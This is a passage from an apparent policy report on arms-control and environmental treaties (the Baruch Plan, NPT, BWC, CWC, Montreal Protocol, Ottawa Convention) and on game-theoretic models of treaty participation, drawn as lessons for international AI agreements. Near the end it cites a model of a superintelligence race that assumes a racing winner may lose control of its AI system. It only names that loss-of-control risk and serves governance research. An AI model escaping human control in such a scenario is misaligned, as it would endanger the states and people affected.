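The vote created no obligations, even though support looked overwhelming. The Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nobody had written a treaty for states to ratify, and the report left the timing of the stages open. More importantly, an agreement was of little use to the United States without the Soviet Union, the country it most feared would build a bomb. Approval from ten other governments, including several with no prospect of building one soon, could not make up for the lack of Soviet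 approval.

The Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission issued two more reports, and in the last, in May 1948, it admitted that the talks had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the parties suspended the discussions that November.

### Whether any plan could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, and their trust in each other had been declining since early 1945. Many American officials valued the bomb as a deterrent and wrongly expected to keep their monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. They think better-run diplomacy would probably have changed little. A deal would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's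 early death or a rough balance of military power between the two countries.

Evidence from the Soviet side generally supports this view. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), the historian David Holloway introduced documents from Stalin's personal files, including cables from Molotov in the autumn of 1946. In October Molotov told Stalin about a planned speech on the veto, the bomb and arms reductions, and in November he suggested adding an international control body set up through the Security Council. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, which holds the documents, concludes that the two men followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. A draft directive from November 1948 still told Soviet delegates to insist on a ban before accepting quotas for atomic production.

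Gromyko was blunter forty years later, when he said he was certain that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb" (quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe from Holloway). He was speaking from memory and had defended the Soviet position in public, so his remark is limited evidence. But it is consistent with Stalin's full commitment to building a bomb from August 1945.

A rival interpretation puts more of the blame on the United States. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite thinks Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". The plan's terms give this view some support. The veto clause added little security but was almost certain to offend the Soviet Union, and the early survey of raw materials would have given the Americans valuable information while requiring them to give up little. Baruch and his colleagues also wanted to make sure the Soviet Union would take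 the blame if the talks failed.

The same terms have less sinister explanations. Baruch was vain and refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he seems to have sincerely believed that a treaty without punishments was worthless. The people who wrote the original report also appear to have been sincere. Wu finds that American officials paid little attention from the beginning to what the Soviet Union might accept, which suggests indifference more than a plot. Given what is known about Stalin, it is also hard to explain why he would have accepted a fairer offer, as the ploy theory implies. But nobody made him one, so we can only infer that he would have refused. The Soviet plan was no easier to accept, since it required the United States to disarm within three months.

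Some Americans wanted to use force to overcome the Soviet refusal. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for the United States to threaten atomic attacks on Soviet nuclear facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Several generals favoured preventive war, starting a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Bostrom's idea that one dominant state could impose controls on everyone else perhaps had its best chance in these years, when only the United States had the bomb. But the American public was tired of war, officials overestimated their lead, and many of them thought they could contain the Soviet Union by other means.

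### What differs with AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied this history for lessons about AI, but they list many ways the comparison is poor. The table gives the differences they saw between nuclear technology and AI in March 2021.

| | Atomic energy | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | States controlled and funded the early work | Private companies do most of the work and will probably continue whatever governments do |
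| Secrecy | Governments guarded the technology closely, though the basic science was widely known | The technology is more international, widely held and public |
| Economic use | Its value was unclear, and few places used it | It is already a major technology worldwide, with lower barriers to entry |
| Visibility of the danger | People can easily see how a bomb is dangerous | Accident risks are subtler, depend more on theory or sound fantastic |
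| Safety | Accidents are probably easier to manage | Complex, adaptive systems make accidents harder to manage |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect tests and missile deployments, and can control supplies with fairly little disruption to industry | Developments are harder to check from outside, and supplies are harder to control |
| Strategic value | Extra weapons add little once a state can retaliate after being attacked | There is no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful |

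The talks of 1946 followed a catastrophic war and the destruction of two cities, which made radical proposals seem reasonable. Future negotiators may have no such disaster to point to. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the great powers of 1946 were in much sharper conflict than today's and knew much less about one another.

Most items in the table suggest that an AI agreement would be harder to reach or to check. But the wide spread of the technology could help in one way. The dispute over stages was difficult partly because one country would have had to surrender a monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe think a balance of power might have made an even-handed bargain easier to find, so states with similar AI capabilities could have less trouble deciding who goes first. They also warn against drawing too much from the outcome of a single case. The negotiators' reasoning is probably better evidence than their failure.

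### Korea and "Uniting for Peace"

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union supported North Korea and could have vetoed any response by the Security Council, but its delegate had been boycotting meetings since January because the Council had not given China's seat to the new communist government in Beijing. In June and July the Council called on North Korea to withdraw, recommended that members help South Korea, and asked the United States to lead a joint military command.

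It was not obvious that the Council could do this. Article 27 required the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, and at least one early commentator had assumed that a motion would fail if a permanent member was absent. The Council instead treated only a vote against as a veto. James finds this reading surprising, but the International Court of Justice later called it generally accepted. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began using the veto again.

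Korea is therefore weak evidence that the Council could deal with an invasion when a permanent member supported the invader. The Council avoided a veto only because of a Soviet mistake that was unlikely to happen twice. Even then, it only recommended military help, so each government decided whether to send troops. Still, the most powerful member of the United Nations was willing to fight in 1950, whereas Britain and France had refused to risk a war over Ethiopia.

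The United States wanted the United Nations to be able to act even when the Soviet delegate was present to cast a veto. In November 1950 it got the General Assembly to adopt resolution 377, known as "Uniting for Peace". The resolution allows the Assembly to meet in an emergency session and recommend collective measures if disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Security Council from responding to a threat to peace. These measures can include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

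No state has a veto in the Assembly, so this removed the obstacle that had worried American officials. But the Assembly could only make recommendations, and a government that voted against one had no duty to send soldiers, stop trading with the aggressor or bring its own army home.

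## How some treaties won almost every state, and what they gave up for it

The General Assembly could only make recommendations, but between 1968 and 1993 governments concluded four treaties that put binding limits on dangerous technologies, and nearly every state has joined them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 covers nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 ban the weapons they are named for, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Near-universal consent is therefore possible, but the negotiators got it by leaving out stricter provisions.

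### Who joined and who stayed out

The NPT had 191 parties in May 2026, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The BWC has 189, according to the United Nations disarmament office's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). The CWC had 193 when its parties met in November 2026, TASS reported in *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, and four states are outside it, according to the Arms Control Association. Every member of the United Nations belongs to the Montreal Protocol.

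| Treaty | Parties | States outside |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 191, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan |
| BWC | 189 | Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria (signed only); Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea, Israel |
| Montreal Protocol | 198, counting the European Union | None |
| CWC | 193 | Israel (signed only); Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan |

Some of these absences mean very little. UNODA estimates that BWC membership would cost Chad 64 dollars and Djibouti, Eritrea and Somalia 21 dollars each. A treaty on a weapon they do not have is probably a low priority for a small foreign ministry, and it is unlikely that all of these governments are holding out for better terms. Comoros and Kiribati joined only in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

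The absences from the NPT matter much more. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all have nuclear weapons. The treaty did win over many states that could have built a bomb, including Japan, Sweden and West Germany, which is a large achievement. But nearly all the missing states are ones the treaty was meant to restrain, and a count of 191 parties doesn't show this.

A dispute over one technology can also keep a state out of a treaty on another. Egypt has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and has long linked joining it to Israel's joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

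### The unequal nuclear bargain

The NPT divides its parties into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear parties may not acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks their civil programmes, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. The five nuclear powers may not transfer weapons or help others get them. They must also pursue disarmament in good faith, but the treaty sets no timetable. No state that already had the bomb had to give it up, so the treaty avoided the demand that had done most to defeat the Baruch Plan.

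Other states had several reasons to accept such a lopsided deal. In 1968 many governments expected nuclear power to become very important, and the treaty promised them help with it. Its preamble, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), refers to the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific information for peaceful purposes. A state with no plans for a bomb also gained a great deal if its neighbours promised not to build one.

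Security guarantees mattered too, though they came mostly from outside the treaty. West Germany and Japan already had American protection. For states without an ally, the Security Council passed a resolution in June 1968 welcoming the stated intention of some nuclear powers to help any non-nuclear party that came under nuclear attack or threat. That help would come through the Council, where the attacker might have a veto. Ukraine got a more specific promise in 1994, when it joined the NPT and agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory. The United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders, and Russia broke that promise in 2014. A government deciding whether to give up a powerful technology in exchange for a similar promise will probably remember this.

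The non-nuclear states once had some leverage, because the treaty was due to run for only 25 years. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* records. Many non-nuclear states have since complained that the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals instead of dismantling them, and To Vima cites the 2005 review conference as one example. Their dissatisfaction has not led to a wave of withdrawals, apparently because most of them still prefer a treaty they resent to a world in which their neighbours are free to build bombs.

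### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The BWC gives no group of states special rights. Its parties promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and they accept very few other obligations. They must take whatever national measures are needed to enforce the ban. Since 1986 they have also agreed to send annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, though the treaty itself does not require this.

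The benefits are also modest. A party can ask for assistance if another state endangers it by breaking the treaty, and in Article X the parties promise to cooperate in peaceful biology. *BWC Article X* (2025) observes that, without a further protocol or an institution to support this promise, each party decides for itself what the promise requires.

States could easily accept the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) because many of them saw little military use for the weapons it banned. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969. The BWC was also easy to accept because it has no inspectorate to check compliance. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but a permanent member may veto action there.

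The Soviet Union took advantage of this. It was one of three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official records, yet after ratifying the treaty it ran an "enormous offensive biological weapons program", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

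Inspectors might not have found the programme. UNODA describes biological weapons as relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal, and the equipment used to make them can also make vaccines. But the American government suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk within a year and had no right under the treaty to inspect the site.

The parties did not add inspections even after this experience. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on verification after more than six years of talks, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats. According to CBW Events, delegates were still negotiating over "possible legally-binding measures" in 2025, and the annual meetings of 2023 and 2024 had held no substantive discussions. Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the treaty still has no independent inspection body.

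### Inspections, trade limits and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the best evidence that states will accept strong treaties. Every party has the same duties, and those with chemical weapons must declare and destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and ordinary chemical plants. Any party can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another party's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, though it can shield some sensitive equipment and papers, and three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can block a request they consider abusive. No party requested a short-notice inspection of this kind in the treaty's first 25 years.

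Trade gave governments a practical reason to join. Parties may not supply non-parties with the most dangerous chemicals on the treaty's lists, and since 2000 they have also been barred from trading with non-parties in a second group of chemicals that industry uses. A country with a chemical industry would therefore lose customers and suppliers by staying out. Governments had little to fear from the inspectors if their country had no such industry.

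Syria, by contrast, joined in September 2013 to avoid threatened airstrikes by the United States and its allies after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. It then gave up a large part of its arsenal. The chemicals it had declared left the country in 2014 and were later destroyed, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared.

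Syria's list of chemical weapons sites was false. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria declared 26 locations, while more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. In March 2017, more than three years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, bombs containing sarin and chlorine fell on the Al-Lataminah area. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped them.

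The response was slow, partly because Russia used its veto in the Security Council. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW had been working out who was behind such attacks, but in November 2017 Russia blocked the renewal of the team's mandate. The conference of all CWC parties, where no state has a veto, set up its own investigation team in June 2018. The new team reported on Al-Lataminah in April 2020. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and correct its records, but Syria did neither.

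In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and that Russia, China and Iran voted against. It was the first time the OPCW had punished a member in this way, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). So the CWC's parties can make a binding decision over the objections of great powers. But this decision took them four years, and the penalty was unlikely to matter much to a government that was willing to drop sarin on its own people.

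Inspectors have since learned more, mostly because the government changed. President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities opened sites and handed over thousands of pages of documents. In May 2026 an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria corrected its declaration in June, and on 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 issues inspectors had raised were still unresolved, so the parties had relaxed their own condition to reward cooperation. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

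Inspections still did more in Syria than the BWC could have done in the Soviet Union. They got most of the declared arsenal out of a country at war and showed early on that the declaration had gaps, but they could not force a hostile government to reveal what it had hidden. Britain now considers Russia, a much stronger state than Syria, the main danger. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine, which Russia has denied.

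### How the Montreal Protocol binds states that lose a vote

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They damage the ozone layer, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later decisions required a full phase-out.

*The London Amendment (1990)* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, 1990) sets out the trade restrictions faced by states that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They were also to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-parties. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it obeyed the limits, but it then had the obligations of membership without a vote on future rules, so it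 had little reason not to join.

Poorer countries got time and money. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years. The London Amendment added a Multilateral Fund to help cover the extra costs of complying. If the money or technology did not arrive, a developing country could report that it could not comply, and the others could not start proceedings against it until they had met to discuss the problem.

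The most unusual part of the Protocol is the way its rules can change. Bringing a new chemical under control takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Tightening the limits on a chemical already covered takes only an "adjustment". Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, as the London Amendment revised it, an adjustment works like this:

1. Experts assess the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information.
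2. The secretariat sends any proposal for new limits or dates to all parties at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties make every effort to reach a consensus.
4. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt the proposal, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
5. The decision binds every party, normally six months after the treaty's depositary, which keeps its official records, sends out notice of it.

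No parliament has to ratify an adjustment, and a state that voted against one cannot opt out of it. If 100 developing and 50 industrialised countries vote, an adjustment needs at least 100 votes, including 51 from developing countries and 26 from industrialised ones. Any single country, however large, could lose that vote, but 25 of the industrialised countries could together block the adjustment even if every developing country supported it.

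The double majority replaced a rule that the winning side had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. That rule had let a few heavy users block a decision. The change gave developing countries as a group the same protection as rich ones, at a time when the Protocol needed large developing countries such as China and India to join.

The procedure has worked quickly. The parties adopted their first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these came into force on 7 March 1991, according to the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The London Amendment, adopted at the same meeting, did not come into force until August 1992, and then only for the states that had ratified it. Some adjustments are small. In 1995, the parties tightened the limit on a group of substitute chemicals by replacing "three point one" with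 "two point eight", as the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* show.

In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, so the Protocol is not evidence that a powerful state would obey after losing a vote. The possibility of a vote probably still affects the talks, because a country that expects to lose has a reason to bargain for a later deadline instead of refusing.

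States seem to have accepted the procedure because it limited what they could lose. A majority could change amounts and dates for chemicals that each party had already agreed to control, but it could not extend the treaty to anything else. Governments had months of warning and could organise a blocking group. A party that could not tolerate the result could withdraw after a year's notice, though it would then face the trade restrictions. Developing countries could also expect help paying for compliance.

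The results have been good. The ozone layer is healing and should recover by around the middle of the century, according to a United Nations handbook (2018). States might also let a majority lower an agreed compute threshold, the amount of training calculation above which rules apply to an AI model. They might be less willing to let a majority regulate a kind of AI system that nobody had foreseen, because that would be closer to an amendment, and the Montreal Protocol's parties kept the right to refuse amendments.

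### Leaving when the threat grows

States can also withdraw from a treaty after joining it. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans its parties from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel landmines. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records that five parties gave notice of withdrawal in 2025: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five border Russia, and all cited security. Lithuania had already left the separate ban on cluster munitions in March 2025.

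Of the five states that withdrew, Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). At least 22 other parties expressed concern about the withdrawals, but the five governments did not change their minds.

Ukraine could not leave so easily, because a withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect six months after notice, but not while the departing state is at war. President Volodymyr Zelensky began withdrawing in June 2025, and a Ukrainian lawmaker quoted in Defense News' *Kyiv plans exit from anti-landmine treaty as mines litter Ukraine* (2025) argued that "we cannot remain bound by restrictions when the enemy faces none". In July Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026)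 calls the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new mines.

Most parties have stayed in the treaty, which still has 162, including Lebanon, which joined in May 2026 during an armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) presents this as proof that states under threat can still commit themselves. The evidence is weaker than that, because Lebanon says it has never produced or exported these mines and has many left to clear from its own land. It had much less to give up than Finland, which has a long border with Russia.

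The five states that left had kept their promise for years while Russia stayed outside the treaty. They withdrew when they came to believe that Russia was more likely to attack them. A country that gives up a useful weapon while its main rival keeps it is relying on peace with that rival, and an AI agreement that left out one of the leading developers would put the others in a similar position. The rule against leaving in wartime may have hastened the withdrawals, because Ukraine's neighbours could see that they would have no lawful way out once a war began.

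## Why states stay out of agreements that would benefit them

The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty feared Russia. A state may also refuse an agreement that would leave every country better off, because it hopes to free-ride on the others. No world government can make it join, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to join and keep to it. Economists have studied how many states such an agreement can hold, mostly with pollution in mind, and their answers range from two or three to the whole world.

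### Barrett's model

The simplest model comes from Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. He imagines N identical countries, each of which either cooperates, for example by cutting pollution, or defects by carrying on as before. If z of them cooperate, the payoffs are:

- bz for each country that defects
- −c + dz for each country that cooperates

Here b is what a defector gains from each cooperating country, and d is what a cooperator gains from each one, including itself. The cost of cooperating is c. Barrett assumes that d is at least as large as b and c is larger than d, so no country would cooperate just for the benefit it gets from its own cooperation.

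Suppose b and d are both 3 and c is 4. A country that cooperates gives up 4 and gets back only 3 from its own effort, so it loses 1 whatever the others do. But its effort also gives every other country 3. With two countries, each gets 2 if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting but all would be better off if all cooperated.

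If the countries faced this choice only once, they would all defect. If they face it repeatedly, they can threaten to stop cooperating if anyone cheats, but the threat has to be credible. Barrett assumes that governments can meet and renegotiate at any time, so punishing a country must still be in the others' joint interest after it has cheated. A threat to end all cooperation forever is therefore not credible, because everyone would soon prefer to resume cooperating.

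A milder threat, called "Getting-Even", works better. A country that has cheated makes amends by cooperating for as many rounds as it cheated, while the others defect. During that time each of the others gets b, from the one country that is cooperating. If they forgave the cheat at once, each would get −c + dN. They will therefore carry out the punishment only if b is at least as large as −c + dN, which is the same as saying that:

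N ≤ (b + c)/d

As N grows, the agreement becomes more valuable to its members, and suspending it to punish one cheat costs them more. Beyond a certain size they would rather forgive, and every country knows this in advance. Barrett shows that no other strategy can sustain full cooperation among more countries under his assumptions. He gives three examples:

| b | c | d | (b + c)/d | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation |
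|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 149 | 1 | 150 | 150 |

With the payoffs in the first row, two countries can punish each other credibly, because the punisher gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get by forgiving. Three countries cannot, because each would get 3 while punishing but 5 if they all went back to cooperating. The payoffs in the second row form the kind of prisoner's dilemma Barrett studies only if there are six or seven countries, so full cooperation fails when the limit is four. The third row allows cooperation among 150 countries, about as many as existed in the mid-1980s.

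The countries in the third example gain little from full cooperation. The total gain from full cooperation is N(−c + dN). In that example each of the 150 countries gains 1, so the world gains 150. If 150 countries had the payoffs in the first row, each would gain 446 and the world would gain 66,900, but at most two countries could sustain full cooperation. A higher cost or a lower benefit makes a universal agreement easier to sustain but less worth having. Barrett concludes that the world can sustain full cooperation only when "a global agreement isn't really needed".

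The gain from cooperation can be small even when the problem is large. Barrett argues that protecting the ozone layer was worth so much to industrial countries that each would have banned ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country had. The treaty's harder task was to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries that hadn't joined.

### Refusing to join

Barrett then asks what happens if every country can be trusted to keep its promises. Countries first decide whether to sign a treaty. The signatories then choose together whether to cooperate, and each of the other countries chooses on its own.

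With five countries and the payoffs in the first row, two sign and cooperate, and three stay out. The two signatories get 2 each and the three free-riders get 6 each. All five would get 11 if they all cooperated, but no free-rider will join on its own, because joining would cut its payoff from 6 to 5. Neither signatory will leave, because the other would then stop cooperating too and both would get nothing.

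The countries are identical, so nothing about them determines which two end up having to act. But if they decide one after another, the first three refuse and leave the last two to act. So a government can gain by refusing early, if the others believe it won't change its mind.

Many treaties contain a minimum participation clause, under which they take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified them. A clause requiring all five countries would leave a country that stayed out with nothing, but only if the others kept the clause. If four ratified and the fifth refused, the four could get 8 each by dropping the clause and going ahead on their own. The fifth would then get 12, which is more than the 11 it would get by joining, so it has good reason to wait.

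A lower threshold is more believable. In the example, a threshold of two works because one country alone would not go ahead. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, let states choose the threshold themselves. They find that some but not all states join, and that a binding clause holds the agreement together. This would explain why governments tempted to free-ride accept such clauses. However, Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more parties than the clause requires. He suspects that most of these clauses help states coordinate and do little to deter free-riding.

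### Why many models stop at three

In Barrett's model, each country either cooperates or doesn't. In much of the later research, countries choose how much to cut their emissions, and each extra cut costs more than the one before. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) reviews this work and shows why the standard version predicts a coalition of at most three countries.

Each member of a coalition considers the benefits to the others, so it cuts its emissions more as the coalition grows. With the simplest numbers, each member of a coalition of three cuts by 2 units at a cost of 2 and gains 4 from the others' cuts, which leaves it better off by 2. If it left, the other two would cut by only 1 unit each and it would still be better off by 2, so it is just willing to stay. In a coalition of four, a member is better off by 4.5 but could get 6 by leaving, so the limit is three. Changing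 the costs and benefits does not change this limit, because the savings from leaving and the harm from the others' response grow in proportion.

Real agreements are often much larger, and one reason economists give is that large agreements require less of their members. Harstad shows that if each member gives the others' interests a weight of w, where 1 means it values them as much as its own, the coalition can have up to 1 + 2/w members. A weight of 1 allows at most three members, while a weight of one-tenth allows 21. This roughly matches the history of climate agreements. Only 37 countries had binding cuts under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, while the Paris Agreement of 2015 has 195 signatories, which set their own targets and are not legally bound to meet them.

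Another reason involves investment and the length of an agreement. A country that has built a lot of clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it for larger cuts at the next negotiation. Countries expect this, so they invest too little when an agreement is about to expire. A long agreement mostly avoids the problem.

Harstad describes how this weakness of short agreements can make a coalition larger:

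1. If every expected member joins, the coalition signs a long agreement and its members invest heavily.
2. If one stays out, the rest sign a short agreement, hoping that it will join next time.
3. Because the agreement is short, they invest little and go on emitting more.
4. The country that stayed out suffers from those emissions too, so it has less reason to stay out.

When new technology is neither very cheap nor very expensive, the coalition can be much larger than three. But the threat to wait for a missing country works only if the members would rather wait than lock in an agreement without it. In a very large coalition, one more member adds little, so the others would lock in the agreement anyway.

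Foresight can also hold a coalition together. Suppose that countries can leave but not return. A coalition of four is unstable because one member would leave and the other three would stay. In a coalition of five, each member can see that if it left, another would follow and only three would remain, so it stays. By the same reasoning, the next stable sizes are 8, 13 and 20. These larger coalitions depend on governments predicting one another's behaviour several steps ahead, which seems difficult when ministers change every few years.

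### Whether states comply because treaties ask little

Barrett was also responding to a dispute about whether treaties need sanctions. On one side, Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states tend to keep their agreements without being threatened. Governments lack the time to recalculate every obligation, so following the rule becomes routine. They also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials feel some duty to obey the law. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and often ineffective. Many violations are not deliberate, and a treaty can work as long as overall compliance stays at a level its parties find acceptable.

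Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove their assumption that states tend to keep agreements, or the opposite assumption that states break agreements whenever it suits them. They ask how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The same difficulty arises in any attempt to infer from wars how willing states are to obey rules in general.

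Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that this is because governments choose treaties they expect to keep. Most of these treaties require only small changes from what governments would have done anyway, so a high rate of compliance does not show that states would keep a demanding treaty without enforcement.

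In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs only the threat of two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishments. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Some of the historical evidence is strong. The second strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. When governments agreed on much deeper trade rules in the 1990s, they also removed the losing party's power to block a ruling. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which required real restraint, Japan cheated systematically and the United States built two aircraft carriers well over the limit.

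The late Cold War treaties are harder to fit into this account, because they required large cuts in missiles and armies with no formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so past Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. They may be right, but this reply makes their theory harder to test.

A later review partly supports both sides. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) examined 224 studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* and found that only trade and finance treaties consistently worked. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make other treaties more effective. But the treaties that worked did so largely by changing norms, as Chayes and Chayes would expect.

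Barrett thinks both sides neglected the decision to join. International law requires states to keep their treaties but doesn't require them to sign any. In his five-country example, every country keeps its promises, but three still free-ride by not joining. He also argues that a treaty able to stop countries from leaving needs no further means to make them comply. The worst thing a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so a punishment that deters leaving also deters cheating.

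This last argument works only if the others can see the cheating. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, point out that a state can join, cheat in secret and still benefit from the others' efforts. In their model, the members pay for an agency that audits them and fines violators. The extra cost makes agreements worthwhile in fewer cases, but the agreements that do form have more members, because each member needs a larger benefit to cover its share.

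Secret cheating is likely to be a serious problem for AI agreements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival powers. The pause can hold only if each country gains at least as much from the pause as that country must spend on monitoring to discourage the other from cheating. In one worked example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start. Barrett's claim that joining is the harder problem is therefore convincing for technologies that outsiders can observe, but much less so for research that a state can hide.

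### When the assumptions change

Barrett models countries as identical, but real countries differ. Harstad notes that these differences often make coalitions smaller, although the countries that gain most can pay others to join. Differences can also make agreement easier, because it may require only the few states that can build the technology. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation if they are patient enough.

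But the 1946 talks failed even though only two countries were essential. The two were far from identical, since only one had the bomb. The model also assumes that the others can punish a cheat later, but a country that wins a decisive military lead by cheating might never have to make amends. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that an AI agreement is more stable when defecting first does less to improve a state's chance of winning the race.

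Barrett also assumes that states face a prisoner's dilemma and that no state can be excluded from the benefits of cooperation. If either assumption is wrong, a state may have much better reasons to join.

| Situation | What a state prefers if the others hold back | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | To go ahead | Free-riding |
| Each state wants restraint if the others restrain themselves | To hold back | Doubt about what the others will do |
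| One defector ruins everything, including for itself | To hold back | Every state has to be reliable |
| Members can deny outsiders something they need | To join, if the loss would be large enough | Members must control the supply and be willing to withhold it |

If each state is willing to hold back as long as the others do, no state has a reason to free-ride, and even a very large agreement can be stable. But a race is stable too, since nobody wants to be the only one holding back. A minimum participation clause is very useful here because the treaty does not bind a government until enough others have joined, which lets it ratify without risk.

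Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma can depend on how bad a disaster would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that either race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, or pause. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which would harm both states. For two equally capable states, a winner that takes everything and moderate uncertainty about who would win, their formulas give these results:

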